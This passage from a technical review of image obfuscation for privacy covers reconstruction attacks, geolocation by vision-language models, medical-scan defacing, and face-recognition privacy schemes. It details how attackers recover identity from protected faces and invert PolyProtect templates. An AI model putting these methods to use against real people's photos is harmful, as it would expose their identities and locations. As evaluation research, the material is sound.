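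None of these PSNR values is high. A blank image in a photo's average shade scores about 12 dB if the photo's pixels typically differ from that average by a quarter of the brightness range. The PSNR values are therefore weak evidence of whether a face or a room is recognisable.

Athanasiou and colleagues argue correctly that no attacker can recover more than the features contain, but this doesn't show how much these features contain. In their own test, a simple classifier could still read hair colour from the protected features 89.9% of the time, against 91.4% before protection. They count this as preserved usefulness, but it is a leak for anyone who wants to hide such attributes. For identity, a detector found a face in 19.8% of the celebrity photos rebuilt from protected features, down from 70.2% without protection. Even the faces rebuilt from unprotected features barely resembled the right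 person, so this test can't show much about identity. Nobody trained a classifier to read identity, sex or age directly from the protected features.

Protection was also slight in a system that answers questions about images, where the DreamSim distance rose only from 0.32 to 0.39. A stronger version reached 0.62 but lowered the score on one test of general ability from 33.8 to 27.8. TrustCLIP makes one kind of reconstruction harder, but it does not show what a new attacker could learn about a chosen attribute.

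### Attackers that need no training

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in ordinary words. Anyone can upload a photo and ask where it was taken or what job the person in it has, without collecting data or training a model.

Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, tested whether blurring or masking sensitive objects stops this. They took 736 photos of 11 well-known landmarks and asked eight questions about the original, blurred and masked versions of each. The group with the least leakage contained 90% of the answers after blurring and 86% after masking.

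Despite the paper's title, the attacker in the tests was LLaVA-1.5, an open model far less capable than the leading online services. The leakage score also counts how much personal information an answer contains, so a confident wrong guess can count as a leak. Measured leakage for the question about marital status rose after blurring or masking. The tests measured usefulness as the similarity between the model's answers to the same eight questions before and after protection. Questions about location scored comparatively well on this measure, which suggests that the model often gave much the same answer to "where is this?" after protection as before.

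Jin and colleagues used much stronger attackers on 500 dashcam photos from 18 European cities. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview placed a photo within half a kilometre of the right spot.

| Treatment | Located within 0.5 km |
|---|---|
| None | 40.2% |
| Text blurred | 37.6% |
| 10% of pixels replaced by blurred values | 28.0% |
| Faint changes tuned against image-recognition models (GeoShield) | 25.2% |
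| One edit by a general image generator | 17.4% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% |

Blurring signs hardly helped because the model also uses buildings, road layout and street furniture. VeilLens asks another AI model, GPT-5, to list the clues that reveal the location, then finds each one in the picture and has a generator paint over it. It checks the result and repeats the process if the location is still apparent. On 100 of the photos, the share located within one kilometre fell from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three.

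The choice of attacking model matters as much as the treatment. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash located 15.8% of the untouched photos to within half a kilometre, and GPT-5.2 located 11.4%. A developer who tested the text blur only with GPT-5.2 would have measured 9.8%, while an attacker with a better model would have located 37.6%.

A general model's success is strong evidence of a leak, because the attack took no effort, but its failure is only weak evidence that the content is hidden. The model was not trained on the obfuscator's output and may refuse to answer. In another test, Jin and colleagues hid people's faces and asked four models how two people in a photo were related. Accuracy over six categories fell from about 70% to between 4% and 6%. An attacker who never looked at the photo would have been right 36% of the time by always answering "professional", the most common category. Accuracy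 so far below chance means that the models almost always gave a wrong answer or none.

### A checklist for a published privacy claim

1. Who attacked? A low score counts for something only if the attacker was a new model trained on the finished obfuscator's output. The paper should try several kinds of model and report the best, as Wu and colleagues did with ten.
2. With what data? The attacker should be able to run the obfuscator and have at least as many labelled images as the developer. For a scheme with a key, the paper should say whether the attacker saw images protected with the same key.
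3. How long did the attacker train? Training should continue until accuracy on new images stops improving. In the PASS tests, the attackers trained for as many passes through the data as the obfuscator, 50 for the faces.
4. Does the same attack work on the originals? If it doesn't, its failure on protected images shows nothing.
5. Which chance level? The minimum is the accuracy of always naming the most common value. If the secret is related to the task, the fair comparison is an attacker who sees only the task label. A result well below chance points to a faulty test.
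6. On how many images? With 100 test images, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and with 1,000 by about 3. If the attacker will have many pictures of one person, the test should combine them.
7. Which secrets did the paper test? Success with one says little about the others.

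## Tasks that need more than a class label

A scheme that works for one task may fail for another, but developers usually test only image classification. Ranke and colleagues, at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, checked how developers had measured the utility of five schemes for scrambling or mixing images. All five had been tested on classification, mostly with small images such as those in CIFAR-10.

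### Why classification is forgiving

A classifier makes one choice per picture, and choosing among 15 animals takes less than 4 bits of information. A photo usually contains several clues to the label, such as a zebra's stripes, colours, outline and surroundings, so a scheme can destroy some of them without changing the answer. Many convolutional classifiers also average the responses of their last layer over the whole picture before choosing a class, so the position of a clue such as a hoof hardly matters.

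The clues a network relies on depend on the kind of image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one kind of clue at a time and found that these networks rely strongly on local shape, contrary to a common view since 2018 that they recognise objects mainly by texture. Networks for remote-sensing images, such as satellite photos, depended heavily on texture, while networks for medical images made more even use of colour. A blur that leaves a dog recognisable could therefore remove the texture that distinguishes two crops in an aerial photo.

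Other tasks need positions and edges. A detector has to draw a box around each object, a pose model has to place each joint, and a segmentation model has to assign every pixel to an object or the background. The usual score for segmentation is the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

where $A$ is the region that the model marks and $B$ is the correct one. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose that a blur smears the edges, and the model marks a square object two pixels too large on every side. For an object 100 pixels wide, the score is $2\times100^2/(100^2+104^2)=0.96$. For one 10 pixels wide, it is $2\times10^2/(10^2+14^2)=0.68$. The class label may be right both times. This is probably one reason why the woodworking obfuscator lost far more small planks than large ones. Pose suffers in a similar way, and in Meta's tests it lost about two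 points from altered faces alone.

Fine-grained classification, of which face recognition is the extreme case, also needs small details, although its output is only a label. Two species of bird may differ only in a ring around the eye, and a classifier can't tell them apart if a scheme removes the ring.

### Three tests on the same pictures

Training a full detector or segmentation model for every filter, strength and key takes a lot of computation, so Ranke and colleagues used tests that need less and that depend on different properties of a picture. They trained every model from scratch on their transformed animal photos, and used the same key for training and testing.

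The first test is classification. The second test rotates two copies of a photo by random angles, crops away the edges that would reveal the rotation, and transforms both copies. A small network then estimates the angle between them. It predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, because 359° and 1° are nearly the same rotation but very different numbers. The error can range from 0° to 180°, so random guessing gives an average error of 90°.

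The third test is a jigsaw puzzle. A transformer receives the shuffled pieces of a transformed picture, cut into a 4 × 4, 6 × 6 or 8 × 8 grid, and has to put them back in order. Random guessing places 6.25% of the pieces correctly in the 4 × 4 puzzle and 1.56% in the 8 × 8 puzzle. A run takes about 9.4 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for rotation.

The table compares the first two tests. Ranke and colleagues show most of these results as curves, so some entries describe the trend.

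| Transformation | Classification (chance 6.67%) | Rotation error (chance 90°) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.00% | 2.48° |
| Very strong blur (70 pixels) | 57.10% | clearly worse only at the strongest blurs |
| Pixel order destroyed across the whole picture | 27.75% | close to chance |
| Colours swapped, brightness inverted, or blocks turned and mirrored | high at most block sizes | hardly changes |
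| Pixels shuffled within blocks | falls as blocks grow | worsens as blocks grow |
| Blocks shuffled | worst for small blocks | worst for small blocks |
| Extended Tanaka scrambling | fairly low at every block size | poor at every block size |

Colours alone are enough to classify a quarter of the animals but reveal almost nothing about which way up a picture is. However, classification does not always tolerate more distortion than rotation estimation. Blur hurts classification early because it removes fur and faces, but a bright sky above dark ground still shows the orientation. Mild blur even made the rotation estimates slightly better than on the originals, probably because it simplified the pictures for such a small network.

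Ranke and colleagues also found that transformations with the same LPIPS score led to very different results depending on the task. A picture's appearance is therefore a poor guide to what a model can still do with it.

The study has only one training run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. The three tests also use different kinds of network, which may account for some of the differences between tasks. Most importantly, Ranke and colleagues have not shown that the tests predict how well a full detector or segmentation model would do. They propose training such models on a sample of the settings to find out.

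### Puzzles that only the key makes solvable

Ranke and colleagues tested a jigsaw solver on images shuffled in two ways that look equally scrambled to a person. When they shuffled the pixels of each window in a different order, the solver's accuracy fell to near chance once the windows were as large as the puzzle pieces. When they shuffled the pixels of every block in the same order, set by a fixed key, the solver still placed most pieces correctly.

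The solver failed under a new key because it had learned regularities that the fixed key left in every picture. Some of these are probably the matches across block edges that Chuman and Kiya's attack exploits. A network can learn them from thousands of puzzles without knowing the key.

A high score under a fixed key therefore doesn't show that a scheme preserves the layout of the picture. It may also indicate weak privacy, since a model that can reassemble scrambled pictures has learned part of what an attacker needs. If the system will always use the same key, the measured accuracy still holds in use, but an attacker with enough scrambled pictures can learn the same rule for reassembling them.

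### Evidence from medical scans

Medical imaging offers better evidence on complete tasks. Hospitals need diagnoses and precise outlines, and they have to hide patients' identities because software can match two X-rays of the same person by the shape of the bones.

*Semantics versus Identity* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared blur with five other methods on chest X-rays and photos of the back of the eye. The paper's own method blanks the regions that most reveal identity, then fills them with an image generator. The generator is guided by features from a medical model, which are first filtered to remove identity information. The table gives results at settings where an attack model re-identified 10% of the patients, using AUROC for diagnosis and Dice for outlining. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random picture with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing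 scores 0.5.

| Task | Originals | Blur | Tian and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: diagnosis (CheXpert) | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.861 |
| X-rays: outlining abnormalities (ChestX-Det) | 0.529 | 0.075 | 0.280 |
| Eyes: diagnosis (EyePACS) | 0.815 | 0.448 | 0.652 |
| Eyes: outlining structures (Refuge2) | 0.901 | 0.224 | 0.547 |

On X-rays, the method kept nearly all of the diagnostic accuracy but only about half of the outlining score. On eye photos, diagnosis suffered more than outlining. Blur left the classifier no better than guessing on EyePACS, a dataset for detecting diabetic eye disease, whose early signs are tiny bleeds. The structures to outline in Refuge2, a glaucoma dataset, are much larger. The size of the relevant detail predicts the loss in performance better than the type of task does.

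Tian and colleagues intend their pictures for existing diagnostic models without further adaptation, so retraining those models might recover part of the loss. The privacy levels are only roughly comparable, because two of the collections lack patient identities and needed a different measure of re-identification. The attack model was trained on ordinary scans with some cropping and blurring, so a newly trained one might identify more than 10%.

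*LAPIS* (Paul, Shovo and Sidibé, 2026) tests its method against attackers adapted to the protected X-rays. The method gathers patient-specific information into a small part of the picture's compressed form, then replaces that part with a mixture from other patients. The attackers' AUC for linking two X-rays of the same person fell from 0.961 to 0.791, which is still well above chance (0.5), so a good deal of identity remained. Disease classification lost only 0.012 compared with pictures that had gone through the same compression without the replacement.

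Scrambling brightness values can reduce accuracy even on an easy medical task. Popescu, Nita and colleagues (2022), in *Non-bijectivity-based image obfuscation method for deep learning based medical applications*, replaced every brightness value in heart X-rays with another from a fixed random table. A network trained on the scrambled images distinguished the left coronary artery from the right 83.48% of the time, compared with 94.73% on the originals and 50% by chance. The table is reversible, so no information was lost. Mapping the brightness values onto only 50 values barely changed accuracy (84.05%). The drop came from the scrambling, which turns smooth changes in brightness into jumps.

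### Removing faces from head scans

A head scan captures the surface of the face, and software can rebuild a recognisable portrait from it. Research archives therefore use *defacing* tools, which cut the face out of the scan or replace it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested three of these tools on 600 scans in *Balancing privacy and performance*. QuickShear deletes everything in front of a plane, PyDeface deletes a face-shaped region, and mri_reface substitutes an average face.

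One task was to outline the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces deep inside the brain. The Dice score of one standard program fell from 0.98 on the original images to 0.90 with QuickShear, 0.91 with PyDeface and 0.95 with mri_reface. The loss is surprising because the ventricles are far from the face. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the altered shape of the head, which disturbs the alignment and brightness statistics that such programs depend on.

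In a second task, AI models answered questions about brain tumours from a few slices of each scan. When an algorithm chose the slices, accuracy fell from 38.8% to between 28.4% and 34.7% after defacing. When radiologists chose them, it fell from 55.9% to between 50.3% and 55.1%. Much of the drop with the algorithm apparently came from its choosing worse slices after defacing.

In a third task, a model wrote reports on emergency head scans. When the scans were defaced, BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with the real reports, fell only slightly, from 0.12 to between 0.10 and 0.11. But three physicians, who didn't know which reports came from defaced scans, rated reports from the original scans 4.75 out of 6 on average and those from defaced scans between 2.13 and 2.35. This gap may be exaggerated, since the 200 test scans appear to come from the same 33,128 scans that the model was trained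 on.

Wang and colleagues warn that defacing may harm AI models trained on defaced scans, but by their description they defaced only the test scans. Their results therefore show how defacing affects existing models, and they recommend training on anonymised scans as a remedy.

Sahlsten, Wahid and colleagues (2023) had already tried that remedy in *Segmentation stability of human head and neck cancer medical images*. They trained a network to outline eight glands and lymph node regions that doctors try to spare during radiotherapy. Five of the eight defacing tools they tested failed on every scan. The table gives Dice scores for the other three on the 29 patients whose scans all three could process. A network trained and tested on the original scans scored 0.760.

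| Tool | Trained on originals, tested on defaced | Trained and tested on defaced | Trained on defaced, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| mask_face | 0.673 | 0.733 | 0.742 |
| fsl_deface | 0.693 | 0.733 | 0.736 |
| PyDeface | 0.406 | 0.653 | 0.449 |

Retraining recovered 60% to 70% of the loss with the first two tools. PyDeface had entirely removed some of the lymph nodes in about four out of five scans, so no amount of training could teach a network to outline them there. PyDeface's true result is worse than 0.653 because Sahlsten and colleagues left the missing structures out of the average.

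A tool that suits one body part can be a poor choice for another. Ammar, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms on deep learning segmentation software*, compared mri_reface with a commercial tool, DeIdentifier, on 50 scans of the head and neck. They measured how closely the outlines that segmentation software drew on defaced scans matched those it drew on the originals. For the brainstem and spinal cord, the match was typically above 0.9 with both tools. For the mouth, it was 0.91 with DeIdentifier but 0.79 with mri_reface, which did best on ventricles in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The same company makes DeIdentifier and the segmentation software, which may have raised DeIdentifier's score.

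### Choosing tests for a planned use

The developer should first work out which image details the decision made with the results depends on. If the smallest is a goggle strap three pixels wide, a filter that removes everything under eight pixels is unsuitable, even if the model is retrained. The table gives suitable measurements for common uses.

| Planned use | What has to survive | What to measure |
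|---|---|---|
| Sorting pictures into broad classes | enough clues of any kind | accuracy for each class |
| Telling similar classes apart | small parts, fine texture | errors between the pairs most easily confused |
| Finding or counting objects | edges and positions | missed objects, by size and distance |
| Assessing posture | position of each joint | change in the final risk score |
| Outlining organs or parts | exact boundaries | Dice for each structure, with 0 for any that the scheme deleted |

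Quick tests like rotation and jigsaw puzzles can rule out bad settings before the compute-intensive training starts. The developer should then test the few remaining settings on the real task, with both a frozen and a retrained model, and count complete failures. QuickShear left the face visible in 14% to 19% of scans and cut into other tissue in 5% to 8%, which would not show up in an average accuracy score.

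### When a second task arrives

The use of protected images can also change after the scheme is in place. A workshop that counts planks from protected video may later want to grade the wood. The obfuscator was trained to keep the information needed for counting and remove as much of the rest as possible, so the video probably no longer shows the grain.

Fioresi and colleagues' video network failed in this way at timing actions when they trained it for action recognition without penalizing large departures from the original features. With the penalty, the timing score was 56.5, close to the 60.8 of the original features, and training on three tasks at once, including timing, raised it to 60.5. When they trained the network only on recordings of daily activities at home, the score was 41.3 even with the penalty.

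A penalty that keeps features for unknown future tasks also preserves private information. On a test of recognising people by their walk, the original features scored 69.7, while the protected features scored 53.5 with the penalty and 26.7 without it. Fioresi and colleagues conclude that leaving out the penalty protects privacy better if the developer never expects another task.

Tian and colleagues found the same trade-off with X-rays. Tuned for classification alone, their method reached an AUROC of 0.819, and attackers re-identified only 0.3% of patients. The general version reached AUROCs between 0.729 and 0.861 on three collections, with a re-identification rate of 10%.

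Once a collection of images is released, people may use it for a second task that nobody could have foreseen. Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole head MRI* (2025) describes a test of whether the facial part of a head scan can predict the density of muscles elsewhere in the body. For the shin muscle, predictions from the original scans correlated with actual density, but predictions from defaced scans did not, whichever tool had removed the face. An image generator could still rebuild faces close to the originals from the defaced scans, so defacing had destroyed useful information without reliably hiding the patients' identities.

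An owner who still has the originals can retrain the obfuscator for both tasks, but this loses some privacy, as Pittaluga and colleagues found with the hidden army base. Making a separate protected version for each task may not be safer. One version might keep body shapes and the other clothing, and a recipient who has both can combine them to identify someone whom neither reveals alone. A privacy test should therefore give the fresh attacker both versions of every picture.

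## Face recognition

Face recognition takes two forms. In verification, somebody claims an identity, for instance with a passport, and the system compares a new photo with one stored record. In identification, the system searches all its records for the person in the photo.

### Why faces are the hardest case

All faces have the same parts in almost the same places, so a recogniser has to rely on small differences in shape and texture. Changes in lighting, angle or age can make two photos of the same person differ more than photos of two different people. A filter that removes fine detail may therefore erase the differences between people while leaving those caused by lighting, angle or age.

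Developers usually can't train the recogniser on the people who will use it. An airport, for example, can't retrain its system whenever a passenger enrols. In *IDFace*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) call this the open-set setting, because the training photos show different people from the eventual users.

False matches also have to be very rare. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 1,000 comparisons, a search through a million records produces about 1,000 false matches. Kim and colleagues tested an ordinary recogniser on IJB-C, a difficult collection of faces, under increasingly strict limits on false matches. When up to one in 100 searches for people not on record could return a false match, the recogniser found the right person in 96.4% of searches. This fell to 85.8% at a limit of one in 1,000 and 65.6% at one in 10,000. These figures are for unprotected photos, so any loss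 from protection would lower them further.

In face recognition, the identity that the system must recognise is also the information to be protected. The leakage bound for this case implies that the best attacker is as accurate as the recogniser. Developers therefore pursue narrower aims. Some methods let a service recognise a face without revealing what it looks like. Others let friends recognise the person in a photo but cause recognition software to fail.

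### Matching by face embedding

Nearly all current systems compare faces through an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a face.

1. Software finds the face in the photo, then crops and aligns it.
2. The network turns the crop into an embedding, typically of 512 numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1.
3. At enrolment, the system stores this embedding, also called a template, with the person's name.
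4. When a new photo arrives, the system computes its embedding, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
5. In verification, the system accepts the person if the cosine exceeds a threshold. In identification, it picks the record with the highest cosine and rejects the person if even that one falls below the threshold.

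The threshold sets the rate of false matches. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) uses the squared distance between embeddings, which equals $2-2\cos\theta$ for embeddings of length 1, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. For ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, it sets the maximum distance at 1.444 for a false match rate of 1% and at 1.18 for 0.1%. These correspond to minimum cosines of 0.28 and 0.41.

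To train such a network, developers give each person in the training collection a learned direction. Write $\theta_j$ for the angle between a photo's embedding and the direction of person $j$, and $y$ for the person in the photo. ArcFace minimises

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor and $m$ a margin. With a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, the loss treats a photo 40° from its own person's direction as if it were 69° away. Training therefore keeps pulling photos of one person together after the network can already tell that person from the others. Afterwards the developers discard the directions and keep the network, which also separates people it has never met.

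A face embedding is almost as sensitive as an image of the face. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one system on five families of embedding and used it to rebuild faces from seven kinds it had not been trained on. The rebuilt faces passed as the right person 40% more often on average than those from earlier methods. A service therefore gains little privacy by deleting its photos and storing plain embeddings.

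### Recognition before and after retraining

Tests of tools that protect photos for social media show how much retraining can recover. Guo and colleagues' FaceLinkGen study tested four tools designed to keep a person recognisable to friends but not to software. TIP-IM and Protego add patterns that confuse face recognition software. PerceptFace generates a similar-looking face that software identifies as someone else, and WDP alters the photo with an image generator.

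The test was to find another photo of each of 192 people in a gallery of 107,676 photos. Nearly all the gallery photos were untouched photos of other people. The tool had protected either the search photo or the matching photo. The table shows how often the matching photo came first in the results, with a ready-made recogniser and with the same recogniser after retraining.

| Tool | Ready-made recogniser | Retrained recogniser |
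|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 89.6% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 88.0% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 82.3% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 48.4% |

Retraining took only 2,048 photos of 1,024 other people. Almost all of the apparent protection from the first three tools came from the mismatch between the altered photos and the recogniser's training data. WDP removed or disguised more identifying information, but the retrained recogniser still identified about half of the people.

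Even the ready-made recogniser matched 91.7% of people when both photos were protected with PerceptFace, and 68.2% when both were protected with WDP. Guo and colleagues explain that several of these tools change a person's face in the same way each time, which amounts to a stable pseudonym. Somebody who posts only protected photos may hide their name, but others can still link the photos to each other.

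### Hiding a face from the service that recognises it

Banks and phone apps often send face images to a remote service because the recogniser is too large for the device. Four methods developed for this setting alter the image on the device and train the recogniser on altered images.

*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components* (Mi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents PartialFace, which uses the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does. The transform describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels by 64 numbers, which give the strength of 64 patterns from broad to fine. Collecting the number for the same pattern from every block produces a channel, a map of where that pattern is strong in the face, so there are 64 channels. People see mainly the broad patterns. Removing the ten strongest channels takes away at least 95% of the total signal strength and leaves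 a picture in which a person can make out almost nothing. A recogniser trained on the other 54 channels is nearly as accurate as one trained on all 64.

An attack model can still rebuild the face from the 54 channels. Sending only a small fixed set of them made the rebuilt faces very blurred, but lowered accuracy by up to 9% on IJB-C and the similar IJB-B, even though the recogniser had trained on that set. The recogniser then relied on parts of the face, such as the forehead and cheeks. PartialFace instead picks a different set for each photo and shuffles the order. Over the course of training, the recogniser receives all the channels, but each photo sent to the service reveals only a few.

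Choosing channels and their order completely at random made training unstable, so the service publishes a fixed list of channel sets and orders, and the device picks from it at random. The sets don't overlap, so 54 channels make six sets of nine. The service doesn't need to know which set the device picked. According to Mi and colleagues, the random choice overcomes the loss of accuracy caused by always using the same set.

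*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents MinusFace, which starts from the information that image compression discards. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, generates a copy of the face, and MinusFace subtracts that copy from the original. If the copy is good, the remainder is blank, which hides the face but also leaves nothing for a recogniser to use, and training on it failed.

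MinusFace therefore subtracts in a representation of 192 channels, made with the same cosine transform. This has 64 times as many numbers as the photo, so many different versions of it turn back into the same picture. Call the representation of the original $x$, that of the copy $x'$, and the step that turns a representation back into a picture $d$. Because $d$ is linear,

$$d(x-x') = d(x)-d(x') \approx 0 .$$

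The remainder $x-x'$ can therefore look blank as a picture and still hold plenty of information. Training a recogniser on this remainder alongside the autoencoder keeps identity information in it. Some of the 192 channels still show a faint face, so MinusFace shuffles the channels into a new random order for each photo and then turns the result into a picture. Shuffling scrambles skin texture, which differs between channels, but largely preserves the outlines of the eyes and nose, which are in the same place in every channel.

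*FaceObfuscator*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues, also removes frequency information that a recogniser does not need. It then interleaves the remaining features so that the gradients used to train a reconstruction network provide little information about how to reduce its error.

### Swapping in a decoy

*DecoyFace* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) leads an attacker to the wrong person. The device runs the first layers of the recogniser and sends the resulting 64-channel features. To find which combinations of channels reveal a face's appearance, the researchers train a reconstruction network and measure which changes to the features alter its pictures most. They select the 32 most influential combinations.

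The device replaces this part of the user's features with the same part from a decoy, another person's face. It divides what is left into 16 groups of channels, keeps three groups from the user, and fills the other 13 from a bank of 5,000 celebrity photos. It then multiplies everything by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. The service replaces the 32 combinations with a fixed average, which cancels the decoy exactly, then rescales the groups and passes them to a recogniser trained on such input.

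The number of groups kept from the user makes a large difference. The table gives verification accuracy on CPLFW, a set of photos taken from different angles, where random guessing scores 50%. Leakage is the share of rebuilt faces that a separate recogniser matched to the true owner.

| Groups | Kept from the user | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 80.98% | 0.12% |
| 16 | 3 | 91.15% | 2.63% |
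| 16 | 4 | 91.17% | 83.48% |
| 32 | 6 | 88.65% | 63.65% |

The second and fourth rows both keep 12 of the 64 channels, but leakage is 24 times as high in one as in the other. Leaving out the random power of two raised leakage from 2.63% to 72.89%, although an attacker could largely cancel that factor by rescaling the features. Both results suggest that the low leakage depends heavily on the limits of this particular attack model. The features still contain identity information, since the service's own recogniser uses it.

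### What the recognisers score on protected faces

Ren and colleagues compared methods on several collections. The table also includes DuetFace, an earlier frequency-based method, and Cloak, a noise method not designed for faces. The LFW and CPLFW columns show accuracy in judging whether two photos show the same person. The IJB-B and IJB-C columns show the share of matching pairs the system accepts when it also accepts one in 10,000 non-matching pairs. The last column shows leakage on LFW, as in the previous table.

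| Method | LFW | CPLFW | IJB-B | IJB-C | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuetFace | 99.82% | 92.37% | 94.00% | 95.51% | 100% |
| Cloak | 99.52% | 90.80% | 79.95% | 81.66% | 100% |
| MinusFace | 99.67% | 90.18% | 93.37% | 94.70% | 83.61% |
| FaceObfuscator | 99.08% | 90.23% | 89.19% | 91.46% | no faces rebuilt |
| DecoyFace | 99.77% | 91.15% | 91.10% | 93.35% | 2.93% |

Every method scores above 99% on LFW, so that test alone would make them look equally accurate. At the stricter setting, Cloak rejects a fifth of true matches, and DecoyFace rejects about 9%, compared with 6% for DuetFace. The MinusFace figures for IJB-B and IJB-C come from its own paper, and Ren and colleagues had to rebuild FaceObfuscator from its published description, so small gaps between rows mean little.

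The leakage column gives results for an eavesdropper who intercepts the features on their way to the service. Ren and colleagues also tested the service itself as the attacker, which can train on the features after its own clean-up step. Across five datasets, leakage to the service was between 0.04% and 0.34% for DecoyFace and between 83.57% and 89.41% for FaceObfuscator. FaceObfuscator stopped the eavesdropper completely, but lost most of its protection once the service processed the features for recognition.

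All of these attackers tried to reconstruct the original photo pixel by pixel. The decoy is designed to mislead that kind of attack, so the tests provide little evidence about an attacker who tries to identify the person directly.

### An attack through the embedding

Guo and colleagues attack identity directly, by distillation. The teacher is an ordinary recogniser $t$, and a copy $s$ learns to produce from a protected face the embedding that $t$ computes from the original. For a photo $x$ and its protected version $P(x)$, training minimises

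$$1-\cos\big(s(P(x)),\,t(x)\big).$$

The training photos showed 30,000 people, and the test photos showed 2,000 others. The attacker then gives the recovered embedding to Arc2Face, a public image generator that draws a face from an embedding. The generated picture shows the same person with an invented pose and expression.

To check whether the generated faces resembled the original people, they tested them on the strictest settings of two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon. The table gives the share of faces that the services accepted as the original person. It also shows results for U-Net, the type of network the methods' developers had used in their own reconstruction tests.

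| Attack and judge | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained as in earlier tests (Face++) | 0.0% | 0.8% | not tested |
| Better-trained U-Net (Face++) | 99.8% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| FaceLinkGen (Face++) | 98.0% | 99.4% | 81.0% |
| FaceLinkGen (Amazon) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 74.9% |
| FaceLinkGen, compared with another photo of the person (Amazon) | 78.4% | 89.0% | 41.9% |

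The first two rows concern the same network. Guo and colleagues added normalisation layers and changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the attack went from failing completely to succeeding almost completely. MinusFace and PartialFace had seemed safe because the earlier attack models had not finished learning.

DecoyFace withstood the better-trained U-Net, which drew the decoy, as Ren and colleagues intended. It failed against FaceLinkGen because the features must contain the user's identity for the recogniser to work, and an attacker can train a network to extract it. The last row reports the more demanding test, since a generated face used for impersonation or in a search engine would usually be compared with a different photo. Faces generated from the embeddings of unprotected photos passed that test 92.6% of the time. By this measure, DecoyFace more than halved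 the attacker's success, while PartialFace barely reduced it.

Guo and colleagues attacked their own reproduction of DecoyFace because the original code was not public. They built it with an automated replication tool and checked it against four published measurements. Leakage under the standard attack was 2.61%, against 2.93% in the original paper, and the other two percentages were also close. The fourth measurement, the average similarity between rebuilt and original faces, was 0.081 in the reproduction and 0.027 in the original. None of the four measures how much identity the recogniser can read, so the reproduction may retain somewhat more than the original. Because leakage changed sharply with one extra group of channels, the exact 81.0% may not hold for the original. However, a system that recognises people as accurately as Ren and colleagues report must retain information about their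 identity, so a large leak is likely in the original too.

The attack also recovers other private attributes. A small classifier on top of the retrained network identified a person's sex from protected faces with 89.4% to 93.5% accuracy, compared with 94.3% from original photos. Its accuracy for race, in seven categories, was 62.2% to 68.6%, compared with 71.3% from original photos.

Against MinusFace, training on about 2,000 people instead of 30,000 was enough to bring the attack close to its maximum success rate. A limit on how often somebody can run the protection software would therefore have to be very strict to help. The attacker does need some pairs of original and protected photos, so a person who finds only one protected file learns little from it. FaceLinkGen also doesn't recover the background and expression of the original photo, although the better-trained U-Net recovered whole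 pictures from photos protected with MinusFace and PartialFace.

### A secret key for each user

FaceLinkGen works against methods without a key, because anyone who can run the software can produce training pairs. Guo and colleagues suggest adding a secret key, so that a login needs both the face and the key. They did not test such a system.

PolyProtect is one example. It transforms the embedding, not the photo, with a key that differs for each user. The key consists of five coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_5$, which are whole numbers between −50 and 50, and five exponents $e_1,\dots,e_5$, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. The first number of the protected template is

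$$p_1 = c_1v_1^{e_1}+c_2v_2^{e_2}+\dots+c_5v_5^{e_5},$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_5$ are the first five numbers of the embedding. The next number uses the next five, or a group that overlaps with the first. With no overlap, 512 numbers shrink to 103. With an overlap of three, they shrink to 255. At each login the system applies the user's key to the new embedding and compares the two protected templates. If a template leaks, the user can get a new key and a new template, which is impossible with a face.

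*A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) re-examined the method, assuming that the attacker has both the template and the key. In theory the attacker can't recover the exact embedding, because 255 equations don't determine 512 unknowns. But recognisers compare only the directions of embeddings, so an approximate answer is enough. Earlier tests used a solver that minimised the Euclidean distance between the real template and the protected version of the attacker's guess, but minimising the angle between them worked much better. With random keys, between 68.5% and 100% of the recovered embeddings passed as the right person at a false match rate of 0.1%.

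The proposed remedy is to generate a random key, attack the resulting template, and keep the key only if the attack fails. This lowered the attacker's success rate to between 0% and 4.4% but made recognition less accurate. With an overlap of three, the system rejected 1.4% of genuine attempts on studio photos, compared with 0.1% for unscreened random keys. On infrared images of drivers in cars, the rejection rate rose from 1.1% to 5.8% for one recogniser and from 1.1% to 8.5% for another. Finding a good key took up to about 30 minutes per person, and the software discarded over 400 keys on average before finding one.

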